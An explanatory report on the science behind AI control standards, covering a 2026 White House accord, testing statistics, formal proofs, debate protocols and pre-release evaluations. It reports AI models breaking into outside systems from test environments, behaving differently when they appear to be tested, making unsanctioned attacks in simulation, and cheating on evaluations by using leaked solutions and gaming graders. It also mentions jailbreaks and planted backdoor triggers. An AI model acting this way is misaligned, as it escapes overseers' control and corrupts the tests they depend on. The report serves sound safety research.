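# The research needed to put AI control standards on a scientific basis

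## What a control standard is and what would ground it in science

A control standard for artificial intelligence (AI) is a stated requirement for keeping an AI system under human control, with a way of checking whether the system meets it. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, six US companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have accepted deadlines for writing their first control standards. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team that monitors model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that an independent board committee is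 to meet by the January date to review compliance. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies only "aim" to hold that meeting.

The pledges are voluntary. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), though the accord's text says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it and told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

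The pledges' lack of detail matters more for the science than whether they bind anyone. The accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish their work and does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Desai argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but the omissions are real. Wheeler objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The January standards, for example, are internal, and the listed commitments do not include publishing them.

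The problem extends beyond this accord. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed blueprint for federal rules on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) and found that the listed obligations had to be met in sequence and had "unstated prerequisites". Evaluations of severe risk and third-party audits were among the requirements that depended on these prerequisites. A law can require an audit by a certain date, but it can't ensure that a method exists to make the audit informative, and for AI systems much of that method is still a research problem.

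### Control and its loss

Control, in the broad sense, is people's ability to direct, correct and stop an AI system. People can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, engineers may be able to shut a system down without knowing how to correct the fault that prompted the shutdown. The phrase "AI control" also refers to a narrower research programme on safeguards for models that may not be trustworthy.

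Definitions of losing control vary in ways that matter to anyone writing a standard. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* describes the risk as harmful autonomous action "without meaningful human oversight or intervention capability". A single agent that deletes a company's files overnight, with nobody watching and nobody able to step in, would fit that wording. A stricter definition covers only situations in which AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. Under that definition, the overnight deletion would be a control failure, and probably a recoverable one. Failures of that kind can be frequent enough to count. But a standard also has to prevent loss of control in the strict sense, which nobody will have observed, so the evidence will have to come from smaller failures and from an argument about how they relate to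 the large one.

### The five parts of a control standard

A requirement can be checked once it specifies five things: the property the system must have, a measure of that property, a threshold, a check that produces the measurement, and the action that follows from the result. For example, the property could be that an authorised person can stop an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself using software tools) in the middle of a task.

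The property has to be defined more precisely, including who counts as authorised and what counts as stopped when the agent has already started other programs or handed part of the job to other agents. The company might require that within five seconds of a stop order from anyone on a named list, the agent and everything it has started take no further action. The measure is the share of stop orders after which something keeps running, and the threshold might be one failure in 10,000 orders. For the check, a tester gives stop orders at random moments during realistic tasks and records what happens. If an agent exceeds the threshold, the action might be to take it off any work where a failed stop could do damage, until a repaired version passes. These numbers are illustrative, and choosing them well is a large part of the difficulty.

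The accord meets this list only in part. The property it names, as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that no company's model should break into computer systems or otherwise enter them "in unintended ways". This wording came after Anthropic reported four cases of its Claude models entering outside systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from test environments, and after Meta and OpenAI disclosed testing incidents of their own. The accord also provides for checks by the internal team and by the outside auditor or evaluator. For action, it calls on companies to remedy the issues they find, but does not specify whether a model must stay out of use in the meantime. It has no measure or threshold, so an auditor can report that monitoring exists and runs, but has no agreed basis for saying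 that a model passed or failed.

### Specification, validation and verification

Safety engineers distinguish between specification, verification and validation. A specification is a precise statement of how the system should behave, such as the five-second rule above. Verification means showing that the system meets its specification, by proof, testing or inspection. Validation means finding out whether the specification captures what people need. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 expert report on priorities for AI safety research, organizes part of its agenda around these distinctions.

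A system can pass verification and still be dangerous. The agent might always halt within five seconds, as the specification requires, but be stopped halfway through moving a hospital's records from one database to another. Half the records would then be in each database, and doctors could rely on neither. Or the operator might be unable to see that the agent had gone wrong, and so give no stop order until the damage was done. More testing against the five-second rule would uncover neither problem, because the flaw is in the rule. The remedy is a better specification, perhaps one that requires the agent to leave its work in a recoverable state and show the operator what it is doing.

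This distinction makes Wheeler's complaint more exact. Under the accord, the outside auditor assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended" by the company, which is verification against a specification the company wrote. The accord gives no outsider the job of validation. The phrase "unintended ways" is similarly unclear about whose intention counts: the developer's, that of the user who set the task, or that of the owner of the computer the model entered. A usable specification might allow the model to connect only to systems on an approved list, which a tester could check without guessing anyone's intentions. It would also forbid some harmless and useful connections, a common drawback of precise rules.

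### What grounding demands of each part

Grounding the property in science means validating it with evidence that a system with this property is easier to direct, correct or stop. The other parts of the standard need different kinds of evidence.

A measure needs validity, which is how well it measures what it claims to. If testers give most of their stop orders when the agent is idle or nearly done, a low failure rate is weak evidence that the agent would stop in the middle of a bank transfer. Researchers can check validity by seeing whether the measure picks out agents they know to be faulty, whether a second measure of the same property agrees with it, and whether a good score predicts good behaviour on tasks outside the test.

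The measurement also needs known error rates. A check can miss real failures or report failures that did not happen, and both rates matter most when failures are rare. Suppose an agent handles ten million tasks a day and fails at one in a million, while a monitor catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good tasks. On an average day, the monitor catches nine of the ten failures but also raises about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a thousand is real, and the people who review them may well stop looking carefully. Saying that a failure is monitored for therefore gives only weak assurance until someone has measured both rates.

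A threshold should follow from the harm it is meant to limit. Deriving it means estimating how many failures a given failure rate produces in a period, what share of them cause damage, and how bad that damage is. A threshold set without this reasoning is only a convention. With 1,000 stop orders a day, a rate of one failure in 10,000 means one failed stop every ten days. That may be tolerable for an agent that books restaurants but is clearly not for one that runs part of a power grid, so the two need different thresholds.

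The check should give the same answer when outsiders repeat it. That requires a written method, access to the same version of the model, a team with no stake in the result, and some agreement on what a thorough check includes. Less than two weeks before the signing, no standard existed for what a rigorous AI audit entails, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Two competent auditors could examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions, and there would be no accepted practice to judge their methods against.

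Finally, the action assumes that the result will carry over from the test to use. A bridge under a test load is unaffected by engineers watching it, but it isn't safe to assume the same of an AI model. Krywko describes work from August 2026 by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, whose researchers kept the tasks the same and varied the apparent identity of the person talking to the model. The effects on the models' behaviour were small on average, but when the person appeared to work at an AI lab, the answers tended to be more cautious and the reasoning longer and more critical. Older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones no longer do, which makes the effect harder to spot. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

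Small average effects do not invalidate every test, but they do mean that a company that relies on a test to release a model should provide separate evidence that the model behaves the same way elsewhere. One way to get that evidence is to sample the model's behaviour when it has no sign that it is being tested, as the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo recommends. Steinhardt is unconvinced by random sampling of real interactions, because it does not let anyone anticipate new problems. Both seem right, so a standard would probably need both advance tests and samples from use, with some study of how well the tests predict behaviour in use.

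### Why scale changes the problem

A failure that happens once in a million uses will occur about ten times a day in a system used ten million times a day. Deployment at scale means use so wide, or in such important work, that rare failures become frequent or severe. Leading AI systems are already deployed at this scale.

Testing before release is badly suited to finding such failures. A tester who ran 10,000 trials of this system would have a 99% chance of seeing no failure at all. What, then, does a clean result show? If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

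$$p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 clean trials a tester can say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At ten million uses a day that still leaves room for 3,000 failures daily. The stop-order threshold of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean trials to establish, and a rate of one in a million would take about three million. Even these figures are optimistic, since they assume that the trials are a fair sample of real use. Thirty thousand variations on a few dozen scenarios are worth much less than thirty thousand independent trials.

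### Comparison with aviation

Civil aviation has a mature standard of this kind. US and European guidance for large aircraft accepts a system failure that would cause a catastrophe only if engineers expect it no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived that figure from the historical record, which showed roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of them due to the aircraft's systems. They wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of one such accident per ten million hours for all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, a number they admitted was arbitrary, and divided the limit among them, which gave one in a billion hours for each.

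Testing an aircraft for a billion hours would take more than 100,000 years, so engineers measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how often they would fail together. If two parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, and fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Even in aviation, the guidance does not accept a failure probability for software, and instead calls for more rigorous development and checking where a fault would have worse consequences.

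AI developers lack most of what made the aviation figure possible. They have no long accident record to supply the first number, and a trained model does not divide into parts with known failure rates. Redundancy also helps less, because two copies of the same model share the same faults. A second copy set to check the first may fail on the same cases, and multiplying their failure rates would then make the pair look far safer than it is.

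## Mathematical theory and proof

A mathematical proof can cover cases that no amount of testing reaches. If someone proves that a program halts within five seconds of a stop order, the result holds for every possible order, as long as the proof's assumptions are true. Trials without a failure, however many, only put an upper limit on the failure rate. RESI (the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, a nonprofit working on the mathematical foundations of AI safety) points out that testing is good at finding faults but can't establish that a whole class of faults is absent.

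In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give reasons to expect this gap to matter for AI. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone who tampers with a model during training can also plant a hidden trigger that is, for cryptographic reasons, very hard for a tester to find. They compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This comparison supports theory in general more than proof in particular, since bridge engineers still rely on measured strengths and generous safety margins.

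### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues propose "guaranteed safe AI", meaning AI systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification. Ideally this evidence is a proof certificate that anyone can check.

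A water tank shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a neural network controls the tank's inlet valve and tries to keep the tank well filled at the lowest pumping cost. The specification is that the water never rises above 100 cm. The world model consists of four assumptions:

- An open valve raises the level by at most 2 cm a second, and nothing else raises it.
- A sensor reads the level every second, with an error of at most 1 cm.
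- The valve shuts within three seconds of an order to close.
- The first reading is below 90 cm.

Nobody can predict everything the network will do, so the engineers put a few lines of ordinary code between it and the valve. After any reading of 90 cm or more, this code commands the valve to close and maintains that command until a reading falls below 90 cm, regardless of the network's output.

The proof is short. Pick any moment and look back to the last reading below 90 cm. The true level was then below 91 cm. Since then, water can have entered for at most four seconds: one second before the next reading and three while the valve was closing. The level $h$ therefore satisfies

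$$h < 90 + 1 + 2 \times (1 + 3) = 99.$$

This argument, written in a formal language, is the certificate. The verifier checks that each step follows and that the code behaves as the argument assumes. Such an argument can be very hard to find but is easy to check. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, people can write a proof checker in a few hundred lines of code, so they need to trust that small program rather than the person or machine that found the proof. The proof also doesn't require understanding the neural network, and the guarantee would still hold if the engineers replaced the network.

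The guarantee fails if the world model is wrong. Rain through an open hatch could make the tank overflow, and so could a sensor stuck at 50 cm. Dalrymple and colleagues would therefore monitor the assumptions while the system runs and hand control to a simple backup when one fails. If the level rises while the valve is shut, for example, the backup could open a drain. They also show that if the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a property proved for $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For the tank, a one-in-a-million chance each second that an assumption fails reduces the guarantee to about 92% for a day and 7% for a month. These are minimum figures, and most broken assumptions would not cause a flood. But further safety work on this tank should probably go into the sensor and the hatch, because the proof is already sound.

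The proposal also allows guarantees weaker than proof. It ranks verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. Ad hoc testing is at level 1 and automated searches for failures are in the middle. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can quantify how much of the system's possible behaviour it has left unexamined.

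### Whether anyone can specify harm

The tank is an easy case because "below 100 cm" has an exact meaning and water follows simple rules. The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that the cases people worry about most have neither advantage. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on the circumstances of the person who takes it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Developers could specify something easier to measure, such as the absence of complaints, but a system that optimises hard for that measure tends to satisfy it in ways that defeat its purpose. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge these problems.

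Researchers outside the proposal have described the same limits. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop organised by Rajeev Alur, contrasts "an autonomous car never drives above the speed limit", which engineers can formalise, with "bad things do not happen". The participants agreed that harm depends on context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of a person who needs assistance. The report adds that formal verification has serious trouble scaling to large systems and often can't handle properties that depend on meaning.

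Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the part of the objection about world models. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, for instance by allowing for a range of human behaviour instead of predicting a single course of action. This is right, but a model that allows for everything people might do will often support no useful guarantee. Second, they argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. This seems the weakest reply, because such an AI needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof must cover every consequence of every permitted action. The AI's own world model may also be unreadable. Third, they point out that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true and a good reason to write assumptions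 down, but it doesn't make them correct.

So the objection still applies to harm in general. Some theorists keep the general goal and replace the written specification with human judgement. Others specify less and apply proof to the software and hardware around the AI.

### Debate before a weaker judge

In debate, two AI systems argue about the answer to a question in front of a human judge who could not have worked out the answer alone. The judge's verdict becomes the reward that trains both systems. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example in which one AI writes a large change to a piece of software and the other claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The two AIs narrow their dispute to which version of a library the live system uses, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the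 code.

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, makes this idea precise. Suppose an answer rests on a calculation of a million steps. The defender commits to a record of the calculation, and the challenger says which half contains a mistake, then repeats this with the half chosen. After about 20 rounds a single step remains, and the judge checks only that step. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proved the much more general result that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

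The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and without that assumption a dishonest debater can win. Beth Barnes described this difficulty in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem, after it had appeared in experiments. For example, a fast test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors. If the number is the product of two large primes, finding them is so hard that widely used encryption depends on it. A dishonest debater could claim that such a number is prime, divide the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges, and claim that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know that one of the ten claims is false, but neither can tell which. The honest debater has to guess a range, which the opponent then divides into ten again. The honest debater guesses correctly in all of the first five rounds in about one in 100,000 debates.

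Earlier work by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided the problem by making debaters write out the whole argument in advance, which gives up the efficiency that made debate attractive. Their newer protocol keeps the narrowing but gives the two debaters different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims.
2. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
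3. The prover picks one subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat the process on that subclaim, until a person judges the last small question directly.

The prover earns a reward when it correctly predicts whether the estimator's numbers are too high or too low, judged against either the estimator's numbers in the next round or the human verdict at the end. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

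In the prime-number case, the estimator no longer has to find the false claim. It gives each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing a factor. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it will probably pick a range without one, where the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. In the next round the error is about one point, so the dishonest prover gains almost nothing.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can limit any dishonest prover to small gains on average, using computation comparable to the prover's. They also prove that an honest prover can secure a minimum payoff. Training that rewards winning should therefore favour correct answers. The result depends on several assumptions, which limit its use in a standard.

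One assumption is that the honest prover can correctly answer every subclaim in its own argument. Another is that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have a limited effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion may be wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$, for a fairly small number $\rho$. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives $\rho = 4$. With $\rho = 4$ and five rounds, training would need on the order of 1,000 debates to produce a useful signal. A mathematical argument with 100 steps has $\rho = 100$, because any one false step can invalidate it. When the prover can find only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects the answer even if it is true, which makes the protocol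 less useful but not less safe. For mathematical subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might supply computer-checked proofs instead.

The number of subclaims at each step must also stay small. The bound on the estimator's computation contains a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten. People must judge the final questions correctly, and training must reach an equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator plays the best response to it. The proof establishes that a good enough estimator exists, but the procedure that constructs it needs the true answers, so nobody could run it.

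The most serious limit for control standards is that the guarantee covers only average accuracy. If all the assumptions hold, the prover answers more than $1 - 5\epsilon$ of questions correctly, where $\epsilon$ now stands for a tolerance that training has to meet. A tolerance of 0.001 would allow up to 0.5% wrong answers, or 50,000 a day in a system that answers ten million questions. Debate might produce a model that is right far more often than its supervisors could check, but the guarantee would still give little assurance against rare, severe failures.

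A published proof can also be wrong. The paper's first version had an error in the main theorem, caused by a faulty definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error.

### Resolution and the AI Security Institute

Irving is now chief scientist of Resolution, a nonprofit formed by researchers from the Alignment Team of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and from Timaeus, which applies a mathematical theory of learning to neural networks. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution commits to looking for solutions to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, and for evidence that the problem is hard.

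Resolution is pursuing several lines of research in the hope that partial success in one will fill gaps in another. Besides debate and related methods, these lines include learning theory, game theory, and "personas", the search for simple patterns behind a model's varied behaviour. Researchers on "heuristic arguments" try to estimate what a model will do from its internal workings, including how often it will do something very rare. This work is directly relevant to control standards because it could be used to estimate the frequency of failures too rare for any practical test to reveal. Learning theory also matters to debate, because a debate protocol with a safe equilibrium is useless if practical training never reaches that equilibrium.

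Resolution hopes to prove asymptotic guarantees, which establish that a training method's chance of producing unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level once quantities such as training time and data are large enough. Such guarantees exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution plans to prove its guarantees under assumptions about training, rather than for neural networks, and then to bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can. A developer could not use such a theorem to calculate a particular model's failure rate, and the quantities required may be impractically large.

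Resolution knows of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed, and is not confident that AI can speed up the research in time. Some critics are more pessimistic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligence, told Irving in a public debate in August 2026 that current human institutions cannot align it. Irving signals strong disagreement in gustaf's *Transcript* (2026).

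Before the move to Resolution, AISI's Alignment Team ran the Alignment Project, a research programme with its own theory agenda. The learning-theory strand starts from the fact that a model can do well on its training objective and still act unsafely when, for instance, its inputs change or an adversary chooses them. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* aims to measure the main factors that shape what a model learns and turn them into "levers of control". RESI draws on cryptography, where researchers turned vague ideas into exact definitions and then built mechanisms to satisfy them. It also aims to prove which safety goals are impossible under stated assumptions, which could help standard-writers avoid requiring them.

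None of this theory yet provides a requirement that an auditor could check. If it matures, it would most naturally support rules about how developers train models.

### ARIA's move towards securing software

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to put guaranteed safe AI into practice. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act on the world only through a verifiable "gatekeeper".

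The plan had one strand for building tools and another for developing the machine learning to use them. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) offered a single organisation an £18 million grant for the machine-learning work, with applications due by 1 October 2025. ARIA then cancelled the award. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would soon have many of the needed abilities anyway. The programme probably would not have chosen a winner.

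ARIA moved the money into the tools, and Nora Ammann later took over as director. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised programme thesis of May 2026, gives a second reason for the change: timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. This is a retreat for control standards, because the abandoned goal would have made proof a general condition for using powerful AI.

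The remaining tool-building has four parts. Theorists are designing a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physical processes, chance and neural networks. Engineers are to build a database that lets many AI agents work on proofs at once and accepts a new entry only if its proof passes the checker. A third group works on ways for people to write and audit specifications, and a fourth on questions such as who decides what risk is acceptable.

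ARIA's *Funded projects* lists mostly university teams. Alessandro Abate's group at Oxford works on certifying AI agents, and Mirco Giacobbe's at Birmingham works on certificates for systems that involve chance. A certificate is often a quantity that provably stays within bounds, where the system is safe as long as it does. For the tank, this quantity could be the current water level plus the most it could still rise before the valve shuts. This sum always stays below 99 cm, and the water level can never exceed it. For a power grid run by a neural network, nobody could write such a quantity by hand, but engineers may be able to train a second network to represent it and then check the result.

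The programme has so far delivered mainly groundwork. Several theory projects have ended, including one by Vanessa Kosoy on learning theory, but in May 2026 Ammann still described defining the common language as a goal. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes maturing the existing tools into "open, usable infrastructure". Dalrymple's preferred demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. The best evidence that this could work is about a decade old and comes from HACMS, a US defence research programme that used formal verification to make software much harder to attack.

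### What cheaper proofs change

The labor required used to be the obvious reason not to prove things about ordinary software. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware). Anthropic reports in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that, in a project with its partner Theorem, the AI model Claude wrote computer-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it found.

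The comparison somewhat overstates the AI's achievement, because the seL4 proof covers everything the kernel's specification requires, while many useful security properties are much narrower. In one example from Anthropic's report, a proof about a library for RISC-V chips shows that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Still, few organisations would have paid for years of expert work to prove even that about a library, and AI may now make that work unnecessary.

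Length is no longer much of an obstacle either. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude ran to 17 million lines, and the communities behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). But a proof needs an exact statement to prove, which safety engineers, unlike mathematicians, usually lack. As proofs become easier to produce, writing the specification therefore becomes the limiting step. Ammann says that trust then rests on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to audit carefully. Dalrymple notes that a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests, because the code must be right in every case, not only the tested ones. An AI can still exploit a weak specification, for example by never opening a tank's inlet valve to satisfy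 the rule that the tank must not overflow.

### Where proof could enter a control standard

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that narrow guarantees may be feasible and useful even if their more ambitious proposals fail. Their examples include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in permitted places or have a remote off switch. None of these needs a definition of harm. The hardware examples do need protection against physical tampering, since attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the chips they run on.

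Proofs for a control standard would naturally begin with the software that surrounds a model, which controls what the model can reach, records what it does and stops it. For example, the accord's promise that models will not enter computer systems in unintended ways could be rewritten as a list of approved connections. Engineers could then prove that a gateway program never forwards a message to an address off the list. The proof would cover every message that passes through the gateway, but not a second connection left open by mistake, so an auditor would still have to inspect the installed system. The auditor would also need evidence that the running program is the one in the proof. Ammann treats this as an open problem whenever a proof passes from one organisation to another.

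The five-second stop rule could work similarly. Engineers might prove that, once a supervising program receives a valid stop order, it withdraws the agent's access and ends every process the agent has started on the company's machines. The proof would not cover jobs the agent had sent to other companies' computers, and the specification should list these as exclusions. Instead of giving tens of thousands of stop orders, testers could then measure how often the clocks, network links and chips violate the proof's assumptions, as aircraft engineers measure how often parts fail.

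If the company published its written specification, outsiders could also challenge the rules themselves. They might ask why the limit is five seconds, or why a certain address is on the list. Proof can't justify those choices. It also can't show whether an operator would notice in time that a stop order was needed, or whether the model behaves well within its boundaries. An agent that can reach only approved addresses could still send the wrong payment to an approved bank, and developers have to test the model to learn how often it would.

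## Tests of models before release

Suppose a company has an AI agent that pays its suppliers, and a verified gateway that limits the agent to approved banks. Even with the gateway, the company can find out whether the agent pays the right amounts only by giving it invoices and checking what it does with them, preferably before it handles real money.

### How testers build an evaluation

The testers first need a task set, in this case a few hundred invoices. Some should be ordinary, and others should contain a difficulty, such as a duplicate bill or a total above the amount the agent may approve alone. The testers use the ordinary invoices to measure how often the agent fails in routine work and the difficult ones to see how it fails where failure is likely. They keep the two sets of results separate because a single average would not accurately describe either.

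Testers decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means bringing out the behaviour they are looking for. The same model can score very differently with clearer instructions, better tools or more attempts. If an agent completes a hard task in 2% of attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 100 independent attempts is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. A report that a model could not do something therefore means little unless it also describes how hard the testers tried to elicit it.

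Scoring is easy when a program can compare the payments with a correct ledger, but harder when someone has to judge whether the agent cheated. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of honest runs, an agent that never cheats will appear to cheat 2% of the time. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at this. Efroni therefore builds shortcuts into coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. This makes the count reliable only for the planted shortcuts.

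Finally, the result needs a threshold that triggers an action. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) gives an example. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity when it can find new security flaws and turn them into attacks on many well-defended systems without a person directing each step. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model at this level, so it could release Astra only with stronger safeguards.

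### Capability and propensity

The Astra threshold concerns capability, or what a model can do, whereas a propensity test measures what a model tends to do when free to choose. The UK's AISI ran a propensity test before the public release of GPT-6 Astra, giving the model cybersecurity evaluations and recording whether it attacked targets it had no permission to attack. Another AI system simulated the environment, so nothing real was at risk. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the model made such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

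That result can be used to compare models tested under the same conditions. It doesn't give the rate of such attacks in the released product, because AISI had switched off the filters that normally block this activity. That was sensible for testing the model, but a standard for the whole system would also need a test with the filters on.

Capability and propensity tests need different elicitation. Capability testers should push the model as hard as a determined user would, because they want to find its limit. Propensity testers may cause the behaviour they meant to observe if they push that hard.

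Cheating may be what testers are counting in a propensity test, but it distorts the score in a capability test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, built an AI tool to search the logs of its own agent tests and found agents using leaked solutions and gaming the grader. A standard that relies on a capability score should therefore require someone to examine the logs.

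Testing a model before release can also be too late, because developers use models inside the company before customers see them, and an agent with access to the company's code and computers can do damage there. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) therefore places alignment testing at the internal deployment stage.

### What a clean result can show

By the rule of three, if the payment agent makes no mistakes in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$. After 1,000 trials without a mistake, the bound is 0.3%, or 30,000 failures a day if the agent handles ten million tasks daily.

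The bound also assumes that the developer tests one model once. A model that fails 0.3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all of 1,000 trials. If a developer tests ten versions with that failure rate and releases the first to pass, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The released version's clean record would look like strong evidence to anyone who did not know about the others. An auditor should therefore ask how many versions the developer tested, and whether it used the same tasks to find faults and to confirm the repairs.

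Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a more general argument about software in 1993, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what someone with no strong prior opinion should expect from a program that has run without failure for some time. The answer is roughly an even chance that it will run for the same time again. A version for separate trials is easy to derive. If every failure rate between 0 and 1 starts out equally plausible, then after $n$ clean trials the probability that the next $m$ are also clean is

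$$\int_0^1 (n+1)(1-p)^n (1-p)^m \, dp = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

If a model completes 1,000 trials without a failure, the chance that it will complete another 1,000 without one is about one half. The chance that it will get through a day of ten million tasks without a failure is about one in 10,000.

Littlewood and Strigini were writing about systems such as aircraft controls. To support a claim that a system meets aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours, engineers relying on testing alone would have to run it for something like a billion hours without failure. An engineer could start with more confidence, based on the design or on experience with similar programs, but most of the final confidence would then come from that starting belief, which would need its own evidence. Littlewood and Strigini found that the other available evidence also supported only modest claims.

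The argument holds for AI, but AI developers have one advantage over aircraft engineers, which is that they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Supporting a failure rate of one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. At ten cents per trial, that would cost $300,000, which a leading developer can easily afford. Long agent tasks at $10 each would bring the cost to $30 million. For short tasks, the number of trials is therefore not the main obstacle. It is much harder to meet the bound's assumptions that the trials are independent, that the tasks represent real use, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

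### Trials that are not independent

Test writers often produce many tasks by varying a few. Twenty versions of the same duplicate invoice, with different names and amounts, mostly test one skill. If each scenario has $m$ variations and the results within a scenario have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ trials carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 50 scenarios with 20 variations each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 trials are worth about 95. The upper bound after a clean result rises from 0.3% to roughly 3%.

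Evan Miller of Anthropic showed in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that accounting for related questions could make the standard error on popular tests more than three times as large as treating the questions as independent. When the error is three times as large, the test provides only about a ninth as much information as its number of questions suggests.

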